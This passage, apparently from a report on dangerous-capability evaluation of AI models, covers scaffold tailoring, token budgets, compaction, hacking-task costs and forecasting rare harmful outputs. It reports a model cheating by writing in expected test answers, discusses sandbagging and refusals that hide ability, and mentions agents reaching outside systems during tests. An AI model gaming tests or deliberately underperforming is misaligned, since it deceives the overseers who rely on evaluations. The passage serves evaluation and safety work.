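The software engineering result is the most suspect. UK AISI adjusted that agent after running practice tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and beyond fixing serious errors it did not try to raise performance. o1 then scored 17 points below Claude. This resembles what METR saw before it tailored its scaffold, but UK AISI did not go on to tailor its agent, so the cause of the gap is unknown. A general reasoning task that asked the agent to work with possibly faulty tools points to a similar problem.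 o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview. A drop that large between versions may have more to do with how the test version called tools than with its reasoning.

US AISI's machine-learning agent had a feature that suits o1, which tends to give up. Its submission tool rejected answers until the model had used 25 messages or half an hour of computing time, and then encouraged it to keep working.

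The institutes presented their results cautiously. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to find techniques that the testers had missed. UK AISI tried only one type of agent on the hacking tasks and said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

### A protocol, and a workday per model

Testers have mostly learned this work by trial and error, and what one team learns may be lost to the next. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that the institute had spent two months putting together for its own teams. In roughly the order a tester would need them, its main instructions are:

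1. Record a baseline for later gains to be measured against.
2. Decide which type of analysis the experiment calls for, and run a small pilot.
3. Keep practice data from leaking into the scored data, and allow for differences between the two.
4. Find and fix egregious failures.
5. Check that the agent uses its outside tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help until they are exhausted.
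6. Report the results in a common format, including the changes that didn't work.

The baseline and the failed changes would help an outside reader most. If a team's last five ideas added nothing, that is some evidence that its agent is near the limit of what this sort of effort can achieve. The evidence is much weaker if the agent was still improving when the team's access ran out. UK AISI also uses these experiments to model attackers with different levels of skill and resources. Its staff are still working out norms for the more intuitive parts of the work.

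Testers differ a great deal in how long they spend fitting prompts, tools and agent software to a model. In June 2025 METR disclosed that it had spent roughly one workday on eliciting each of six Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It used one scaffold, Triframe, with slight changes for each model, and ran every model eight times on 131 tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024, but added that other scaffolds might draw out their abilities much more effectively.

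That caveat could change the conclusion. DeepSeek's best model had a time horizon of 31 minutes. If tailoring had doubled it, as it roughly doubled o1's result in METR's earlier test, the model would have reached 62 minutes, above the 54 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Nobody knows whether it would have doubled, and the ranges of uncertainty are wide. But because METR reported its effort in working time, readers can consider whether tailoring would have changed the result, which they couldn't do from a score alone.

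### How much a better scaffold adds

The gains vary so much between cases that no single correction would be safe. METR's earlier work on GPT-4 agents raised their score by 8 points, which might have been chance, while its work on o1 took the model from behind the best public competitor to ahead of it. In the joint test, a Python interpreter with biology packages raised every model's score on questions about DNA and protein sequences but made little difference on questions about molecular cloning.

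Even the choice between two ready-made scaffolds can matter. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) reports scores for two scaffolds written by people, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. On software engineering problems, they scored 63.7% and 54.4% respectively, a gap well outside the spread between repeated runs. On command-line tasks, they scored 32.6% and 28.5%, a difference small enough to be noise. A tester who picked OpenHands for the software engineering problems would have measured a score about nine points lower than with Terminus-2, before any tailoring.

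The paper mainly tested whether AI agents can build scaffolds themselves. As of June 2026, they mostly couldn't match human-built ones, so building a good scaffold still took skilled people. Only 5 of the 39 combinations tested beat the human average, and 4 of those 5 used Anthropic's Claude models. If the next models do better, a tester could search through many more scaffolds in a short period of access, but so could an attacker with very little skill.

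Newer models may still need prompts, tools and agent software tailored to them, even though developers now train them to use tools. The newer o1, for example, gained more from tailoring than GPT-4 did. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models need less of this work. METR gave o1-preview its own scaffold, but its June 2025 table lists variants of a single scaffold for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and the DeepSeek models. Reasoning models after o1-preview may have had similar enough needs for one design to serve them all. But a scaffold that works on a new model straight away may still be far from the best one for it, as METR warned about the DeepSeek models.

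### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Whatever the scaffold, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse a hacking task it could do, and an automatic grader will mark that as a failure. If the model refuses 40% of attempts and succeeds in half of the rest, it scores 30%, while someone who has got round the refusals would see a success rate closer to 50%. Excluding refused attempts helps only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, which is unlikely when it has most reason to refuse the most dangerous tasks.

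The International Network asks testers to record whether safeguards were on or off, and says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. A model may also refuse subtly, for example by answering vaguely, and a search for phrases like "I can't help" will miss this. The guidance suggests using another model to scan transcripts, after checking it against human judgement on a sample. A similar problem arises when whoever runs the model serves a degraded version, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely to save money. Testers can often catch this by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

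CAISI, as the US institute is now called, warns that spot checks of transcripts may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. In METR's DeepSeek tests, one model tried to cheat 15 times in about 1,050 runs, for instance by writing in the answers that the scoring tests expected. Someone who read 50 of those transcripts at random would have had almost an even chance of seeing no cheating. METR found the attempts by having another model score every transcript and then checking the high scores by hand.

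The hardest case is sandbagging, in which a model holds back on purpose. METR says its setup is not robust to it. The usual methods rely on the model trying, so that a failure points to a fault in the scaffold or a limit in the model, but a sandbagging model could fail in ways that look the same. Half of o1's sampled failures were cases of giving up early. Nothing suggests that o1 did this strategically, but a transcript of a model giving up doesn't show why it did.

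A model would presumably have to suspect that it was being tested before it chose to fail. Testers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unstated awareness is an open research problem. Further training on the practice tasks, which METR's guidelines already allow, is a more promising check because it rewards the model for succeeding and might bring out an ability that prompts did not. However, it requires more access than outside testers often get, and it works only if the practice tasks use the ability that the model is hiding.

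## Raising the token budget and reading the curve

Once a model has prompts and tools that suit it, testers can find out how much more it would do with a larger token budget. They can run each task a few times at the largest feasible budget, record when each run first succeeds, and work out afterwards how the model would have done with smaller budgets. This takes less compute than repeating the whole test at each budget.

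### Building a curve from long runs

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve as follows. For each run i, sᵢ is the final score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Each run then has its own curve with a single step in it:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The overall curve is the average over all N runs:

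S(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ(t)

On a task marked right or wrong, S(t) is the share of runs that had succeeded by the time they had used t tokens.

In an invented example, a tester runs one hacking task ten times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Five runs succeed, after 1.5, 3, 4, 4.5 and 22 million tokens, and the other five reach the cap without succeeding.

| Budget per run | Runs solved | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
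|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 19.5 million | 19.5 million |
| 5 million | 4 | 43 million | 10.8 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 73 million | 18.3 million |
| 25 million | 5 | 160 million | 32 million |
| 50 million | 5 | 285 million | 57 million |

A tester who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported 40%, and might have concluded from the flat stretch between 5 and 10 million that more compute wouldn't help.

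The curve may be too low at small budgets if those points come from runs with a larger budget. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), for example, the agents received messages telling them how many tokens they had left. A model told it has 50 million tokens may use the first 5 million to explore, whereas with a cap of 5 million it would have moved to an answer sooner. That makes the gain from a bigger budget look larger than it is. Testers can check for this by running a sample of the tasks separately at the smaller budget.

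The formula also means the curve never falls, even if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in each run, success rates dropped on most of their benchmarks. This hardly matters for a hacker, who can usually tell when an attack has worked, but it matters more for someone following medical or laboratory advice, who can't easily tell which of several answers is right.

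### Keeping a long run going

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. For some models in the June study, this was 200,000 tokens. Token budgets can be hundreds of times larger because they count everything the model reads and writes, and the software resends the whole history to the model at every step.

If each step adds *a* tokens to the history, the model has read roughly *a* × *k*²/2 tokens in total after *k* steps. The history fills a window of *W* tokens after *W*/*a* steps, when the run has used about *W*²/(2*a*) tokens. With a 200,000-token window and 2,000 new tokens per step, the run has to stop after 100 steps and 10 million tokens. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million would then change nothing, and the curve would look flat because the window was full, regardless of the model's ability.

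Testers get round this with compaction, which shortens the old part of the history so that the run can continue. According to *Compaction*, part of the manual for testing software made by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the software can delete old tool results and reasoning, drop the oldest messages, ask a model to summarise the history, or use a compaction service from OpenAI or Anthropic. By default, compaction starts when the history reaches 90% of the context window. The software keeps the full record, so testers can still read everything the model did.

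McFadyen and colleagues summarized the history whenever it reached 130,000 tokens. In the example above, if each summary is 10,000 tokens long, the history takes 60 steps and about 4.2 million tokens to fill up again. A budget of 50 million tokens then allows about 700 steps, compared with 100 without compaction.

A summary can lose something the model needs later, so testers have to choose how much to compact. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the effect of compaction separately from other changes to the scaffold. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) compares runs that differ only in whether the agent software's built-in compaction feature is on. With a model of 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, compaction raised the success rate on long software tasks by 12.3 points. That is a large gain, but the test had only 100 tasks, not all of them long, and the result was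 barely significant (p = 0.043).

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) reports that limiting an agent's history to around 50,000 tokens cut costs by up to a factor of three compared with limits above 120,000, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agents re-examined code that had been trimmed from their history. So even when compaction doesn't change the final success rate, it can change how many tokens each success takes, which moves the curve left or right. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in late 2025, a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple one and could not run both on exactly the same tasks.

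Long runs also need strong containment, because agents under test reached outside systems in 2026. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* also reports that a swarm of autonomous agents recently kept up an intrusion for several days.

### The hacking tests of March 2026

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, published evidence that common test budgets were too small. Until then extra budget had rarely seemed to matter, as METR had found with its GPT-4 agents. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost of testing.

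AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Both used compaction or something close to it.

Success rates rose with token budget for both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a 71-task set, the size of AISI's hacking suite in the June study, that would be about six solvable tasks missed by a 10-million-token test.

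AISI also wrote that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens "might" reach 30% at 50 million. This hypothetical example illustrates how a larger budget could carry a model over a capability threshold. The success rate would have to rise by about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is more than the average gain on any of the five non-hacking benchmarks in the June study.

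AISI noted that its results covered only hacking. Its samples were big enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could change with more data. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, though models running in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used long runs.

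The runs were cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a developer can easily afford before a launch. The cost rises when testers want many hard tasks, many repeats and several versions of the model, and AISI expects it to keep rising as token budgets grow.

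### Cost per success

The expected cost per success can help a tester decide how far to raise the token budget. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed this measure in December 2025, defining it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an average run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p.

Irregular gives two cases from its own tests. One model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 a run, that comes to $224 per success. On a challenge that involved moving through a network and exploiting a recently published flaw, the success rate was 4.16% and the average run cost $40.18, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either attack, though a reader who saw only the success rates might think both were impractical.

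These estimates can be very rough. A rate of 4.16% is about one in 24, so the $965 estimate may be based on one or two successes. If there was exactly one success in 24 runs, the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

Cost-per-success figures also depend on when the tester stops each run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on failed runs that continued to the limit of 1,000 turns. If the tester had stopped every run at $10, and no successful run had needed more than that, the cost per success would have been about $240.

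AISI and Irregular suggest using the cost per success to choose a token budget. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can plot it against the budget and look for the lowest point. Both organisations found this fall and rise in their data on difficult challenges.

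This works well for estimating an attacker's costs, because an attacker who can start again will stop a bad run early. But it has a serious weakness as a guide to what the model can do at all, because it can miss tasks the model is able to solve. In the invented example, the cost per success is lowest at 5 million tokens, where the success rate is 40%, so the run that succeeded at 22 million doesn't count. If that run had been the only success on a harder task, a tester who stopped at 5 million would have reported the task as unsolved. A budget chosen this way could miss AISI's 8% of tasks.

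Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent on an unsolved task before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. Irregular also concedes that cost is the wrong measure for some attackers. A state trying to break into one closely watched system may get only a few attempts before someone notices, so it needs a high success rate more than a low price.

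*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents at fixed levels of spending and finds that performance scales differently on attack challenges and defensive investigations, with attackers doing better as they use more compute. If that holds up, raising the budget for both attackers and defenders may not help them equally.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The March results did not show whether the same thing happens outside hacking. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks in mathematics, expert knowledge, software and medicine. They used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. Every model ran in the same simple scaffold and attempted each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In five of the ten attempts, the model was told whether each answer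 it submitted was right.

They added two sets of AISI's earlier hacking data to these. One covers ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other covers five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

For the five main benchmarks, the study compares the score at the cap with the score at the largest budget that published tests typically allow. The last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

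| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
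| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The slope in the fifth column suggests that TerminalBench scores are still far from leveling off, even though the gain in the fourth column is small. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget by only about a third, so the score had little room to move. The slope is steeper than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which gained nine times as many points, but it is uncertain because it comes from such a short stretch of the curve.

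The spreads are wide, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam they are almost as large as the gains, so an average of 12 points is a poor guide to any one model's gain. The FrontierMath result is the less reliable of the two because the study used only 12 of its problems, which are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't.

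The study is a conservative test of what compute can do. It used one general scaffold without tailoring it to each model. It varied only the total length of a run and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call.

None of the seven benchmarks measures help with biological or chemical weapons. HealthBench is perhaps the closest, since it tests medical knowledge without tools. Extra tokens barely improved its scores. That might be because a model either has the knowledge or lacks it, but McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that the scaffold and the automatic grader contributed. It would be rash to conclude from this result that a small budget is enough for a biological weapons test, particularly one in which the model can search, run code or plan over many steps.

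### Why AISI later reported 25% for software

In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* presented the same line of work to a wider audience. It reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%, a much larger figure than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the June study.

The main reason is that the two figures use different starting budgets. McFadyen and colleagues started from the highest published budgets, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. AISI's July figure starts at 1 million tokens and includes those gains.

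For TerminalBench, the July starting point is closer to ordinary practice. The benchmark limits time instead of tokens, allowing from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the shortest limit is worth about 0.9 million tokens and the longest about 7.3 million. Since the median limit is 15 minutes, most tasks in a standard test get far less than 7.3 million. For SWE-Bench Pro, practice varies between testers. Published tests allow between 50 and 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens, so the capability they miss ranges from a good deal at the lowest limits to almost none at the highest.

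The 25% is also probably a relative increase, such as a ten-point rise from 40% to 50%. AISI didn't specify, but its figure for Humanity's Last Exam suggests this. AISI reported a gain of about 22% on that benchmark up to 5 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. The curve never falls, so starting later on the same runs can't give a bigger gain in points.

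### Testing whether a curve has flattened

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep it is at the end. If y(cap) is the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) the score at half of it, the growth at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate g is the score gain from the last doubling of the token cap, divided by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 37% at half the cap and 40% at the cap has g = 3/0.3, or about 10 points. The study calls growth weak if g is below 1, so this curve is still rising strongly and 40% is a lower bound on the model's capability.

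A gain of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget is only 0.3 points over the last doubling, so the test is very sensitive. On the 71 hacking challenges, each model had 355 runs. One success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.9 and two give 1.9, so two late successes are enough to label the curve as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs for each feedback rule, a single late success gives g = 5.5. A curve labelled "still rising" may therefore be growing very little, or the label may be due to luck. For safety testing, this error is better than a false plateau, because it leads to another run at a higher cap, while a false plateau could help justify releasing a dangerous model.

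By this test, scores on the hacking challenges and TerminalBench were still rising at the cap for every model. On The Last Ones, scores for three of the five models were still rising at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because the attack was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview, the newest model, had levelled off near the top. AISI's earlier *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had tested seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and found no plateau.

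On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

### What newer models do with a larger budget

AISI concluded in July that newer models benefit more from extra compute than older ones. The June data support this strongly for hacking and less clearly for other tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rises after it starts to solve tasks, then correlated that slope with the model's release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, 0.60 on both FrontierMath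 and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Only six models were tested on the non-hacking benchmarks, so even the 0.60 correlations could be due to chance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reaches a similarly mixed view. The largest token budget that models can use productively has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A fixed-budget test can understate what newer models can do even if they improve no faster per token, because they keep improving up to larger budgets than older models do.

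Newer models also tend to do better at small budgets. The June study's estimates imply that the newest needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on hacking challenges the models could solve, or about 40% as many on the challenges that every model solved. A tester with a small budget will therefore see some of the improvement, but will miss success on the harder tasks, which take the most tokens and which newer models have only recently begun to solve. AISI's estimates of the time horizon for hacking also rise with the budget for the same reason.

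However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a good curve for one model doesn't guarantee that its successor will need fewer tokens for every task.

### False plateaus and false rises

A cap on turns can make a curve look flat. Suppose a tester allows 50 million tokens but only 100 turns. With the step size used earlier, the model runs out of turns after about 10 million tokens. On a chart that runs to 50 million, the curve is flat for the last 40 million because no run used those tokens. The same happens if a time limit ends the run first. Token use also grows faster than the number of turns. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 turns use about 34 times as many tokens as 50 turns, largely because the model re-reads a longer history at each step.

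Testers can detect this by recording why each run ended. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% of runs used up all their tokens, so a larger budget could plausibly have changed the result. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% did. The software stopped nearly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro runs because the model had submitted essentially the same wrong answer three or more times in a row. More tokens would not have helped those runs under the study's rules. But the stopping rule also limits the model, which might have found a better answer if it had been made to abandon its first idea. The rule also relied on a separate model to decide which answers counted as the same.

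METR ran into the opposite problem, a curve that was still rising at the token cap even though a larger budget added little. When it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, with 8 million tokens, the curve had not levelled off. METR worried that it had allowed too few tokens and repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. One possible explanation for the rise is that agents hurry to submit their work near the end of their budget, which bunches successes near the cap wherever it is set. In the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR traced a small bump at the end of some curves to a reminder that told the model to submit before its tokens ran out.

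That test had a budget of 32 million tokens, the largest METR had used, and the gains beyond 5 million were modest. METR had raised the budget partly because the interface OpenAI provided made its scaffold use more tokens per action, so 32 million tokens allowed fewer actions than in its earlier tests. METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

AISI took METR's results as a sign that the gains seen in hacking may not extend to all software work. Part of the difference may come from task length. AISI found in July that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person, so the curve for a set of mostly shorter tasks will flatten early, whatever the model could do on longer ones. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack with a budget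 below 30 million tokens.

### When to stop raising the budget

AISI is working on what it calls a minimum informative budget, the smallest budget at which the result can be trusted. To find it, testers check whether the hardest tasks a model can solve keep getting harder as they add compute. If so, they can't yet tell whether the model is weak or the test ended too soon. This is a better stopping rule than the dip in cost per success, because a single late success on a new task is a reason to keep testing.

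A flat curve still can't rule out a task that the model would solve only at ten times the cap, and the invented example shows how a curve can stay flat for a while and then rise again. A tester can gain some confidence by repeating the measurement at a much higher cap, as METR did with Opus 4.5, and by checking that failed runs ended because the model had stopped making progress. For the longest tasks, higher caps soon become expensive. AISI reports that on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models recreate existing programs, one recent model got further than its predecessors but needed as many as 1 billion tokens, 20 times the cap in AISI's March test.

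## Counting repeated attempts

A larger token budget makes one attempt longer, but a user can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 independent attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. Testers often make only five or ten attempts per task. With five, they would see only failures about nine times out of ten, while an attacker who made a hundred attempts would probably succeed.

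Five straight failures therefore rule out very little. A model with a true success rate of p fails five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.45. At 95% confidence, the model might still do the task almost half the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing only failures if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
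| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 50 | 6% | 36% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

AISI's hacking tests cost $10 a run on average, so 300 attempts cost $3,000 per task, or $213,000 for all 71 challenges in its suite. Even then, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all 300 about three times in four.

People run a released model far more often than any tester can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of 1,000 such requests would have only a 0.1% chance of producing one. Most requests to a released model have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, though, so the relevant number for misuse is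 the number of attempts at the harmful task, which may be a tiny fraction of the total.

### Attempts that are not independent

The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, and an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it would solve about 87 of them with 100 attempts at each. If it always succeeds on two tasks and never on the rest, it would solve two with the same number of attempts.

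Real models fall between these extremes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 and 150 answers to each of 5,694 prompts that might draw an unsafe reply. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small public model, gave unsafe answers about 7.5% of the time with either number of answers. If every prompt had carried that same risk, nearly all would have produced an unsafe answer within 150 tries, but only 27% did. For Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, the average rate was 0.63%. The formula predicts that 61% of prompts would fail at least once, but 5% did. Using an average rate in the formula can therefore overstate the danger several times over.

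In the same experiment, Qwen gave only safe answers to 4,923 prompts in five tries each, but 790 of those prompts (16%) produced an unsafe answer in the longer test. A few attempts per prompt were enough to measure the average rate of unsafe answers, but not to identify which prompts could produce one. Testers can direct extra attempts to the prompts most likely to fail. When the researchers used features of the text to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk, 41% of the top tenth later failed.

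Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts, and one who sends near-identical requests may do worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A curve of success rate against number of attempts depends on the attack method and how success is judged, as well as on the model.

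Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small public models 10,000 times, with no jailbreak and no change of wording. With one answer per request, always taking the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, so a test of this kind would have rated them equally safe. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 18%.

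These experiments measure whether a model will ever comply with a request it normally refuses, not whether it can do something hard. Both matter once a model is released, because someone trying to misuse it needs it to comply and to succeed.

Testers need more samples to detect rarer failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 answers, and suggests stopping there to save money. That works for common failures, but a prompt that fails once in a thousand answers would show no failures in 50 answers about 95% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero.

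### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to show. Instead of recording whether each query produced a harmful answer, they estimated its elicitation probability, the chance that it would. A query with a chance of one in 100,000 looks safe after a few samples, but its probability is still information about how close the model comes to failing. The method has five steps:

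1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and find each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to find Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, the score that only one query in n exceeds.
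5. Convert this back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))), which is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high value falls exponentially as that value rises, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), and the worst query has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by the same factor.

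| One query in | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | from the test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | from the test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1,600 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 360 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 110 | forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. The same line also gives the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour is above any chosen value. It also gives the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability for query i.

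Jones and colleagues checked the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries, and they threw out any that already contained the key word of the answer. They mostly measured the probability that the model would reply with one particular sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. They then used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast this probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the true figure. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions, which lack the later training that makes a model an assistant.

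Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. The error to avoid in safety testing is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

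A model can give the same information in many wordings, so the probability of any one wording understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast gave warning of this.

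The researchers acknowledge several limits. The forecast rests on ten queries, so a different random sample could change it. Test and release queries must come from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adjust their queries to the model's replies, as real ones would. The researchers also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but generating enough to check would cost too much.

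In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the forecast to real user prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset, predicting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set.

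They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the tail of the scores stays straight out to the size of the deployment, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test then describe only the ordinary queries. Better line-fitting can't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably. This worked in small experiments, including a password game and a simulated grid with traps.

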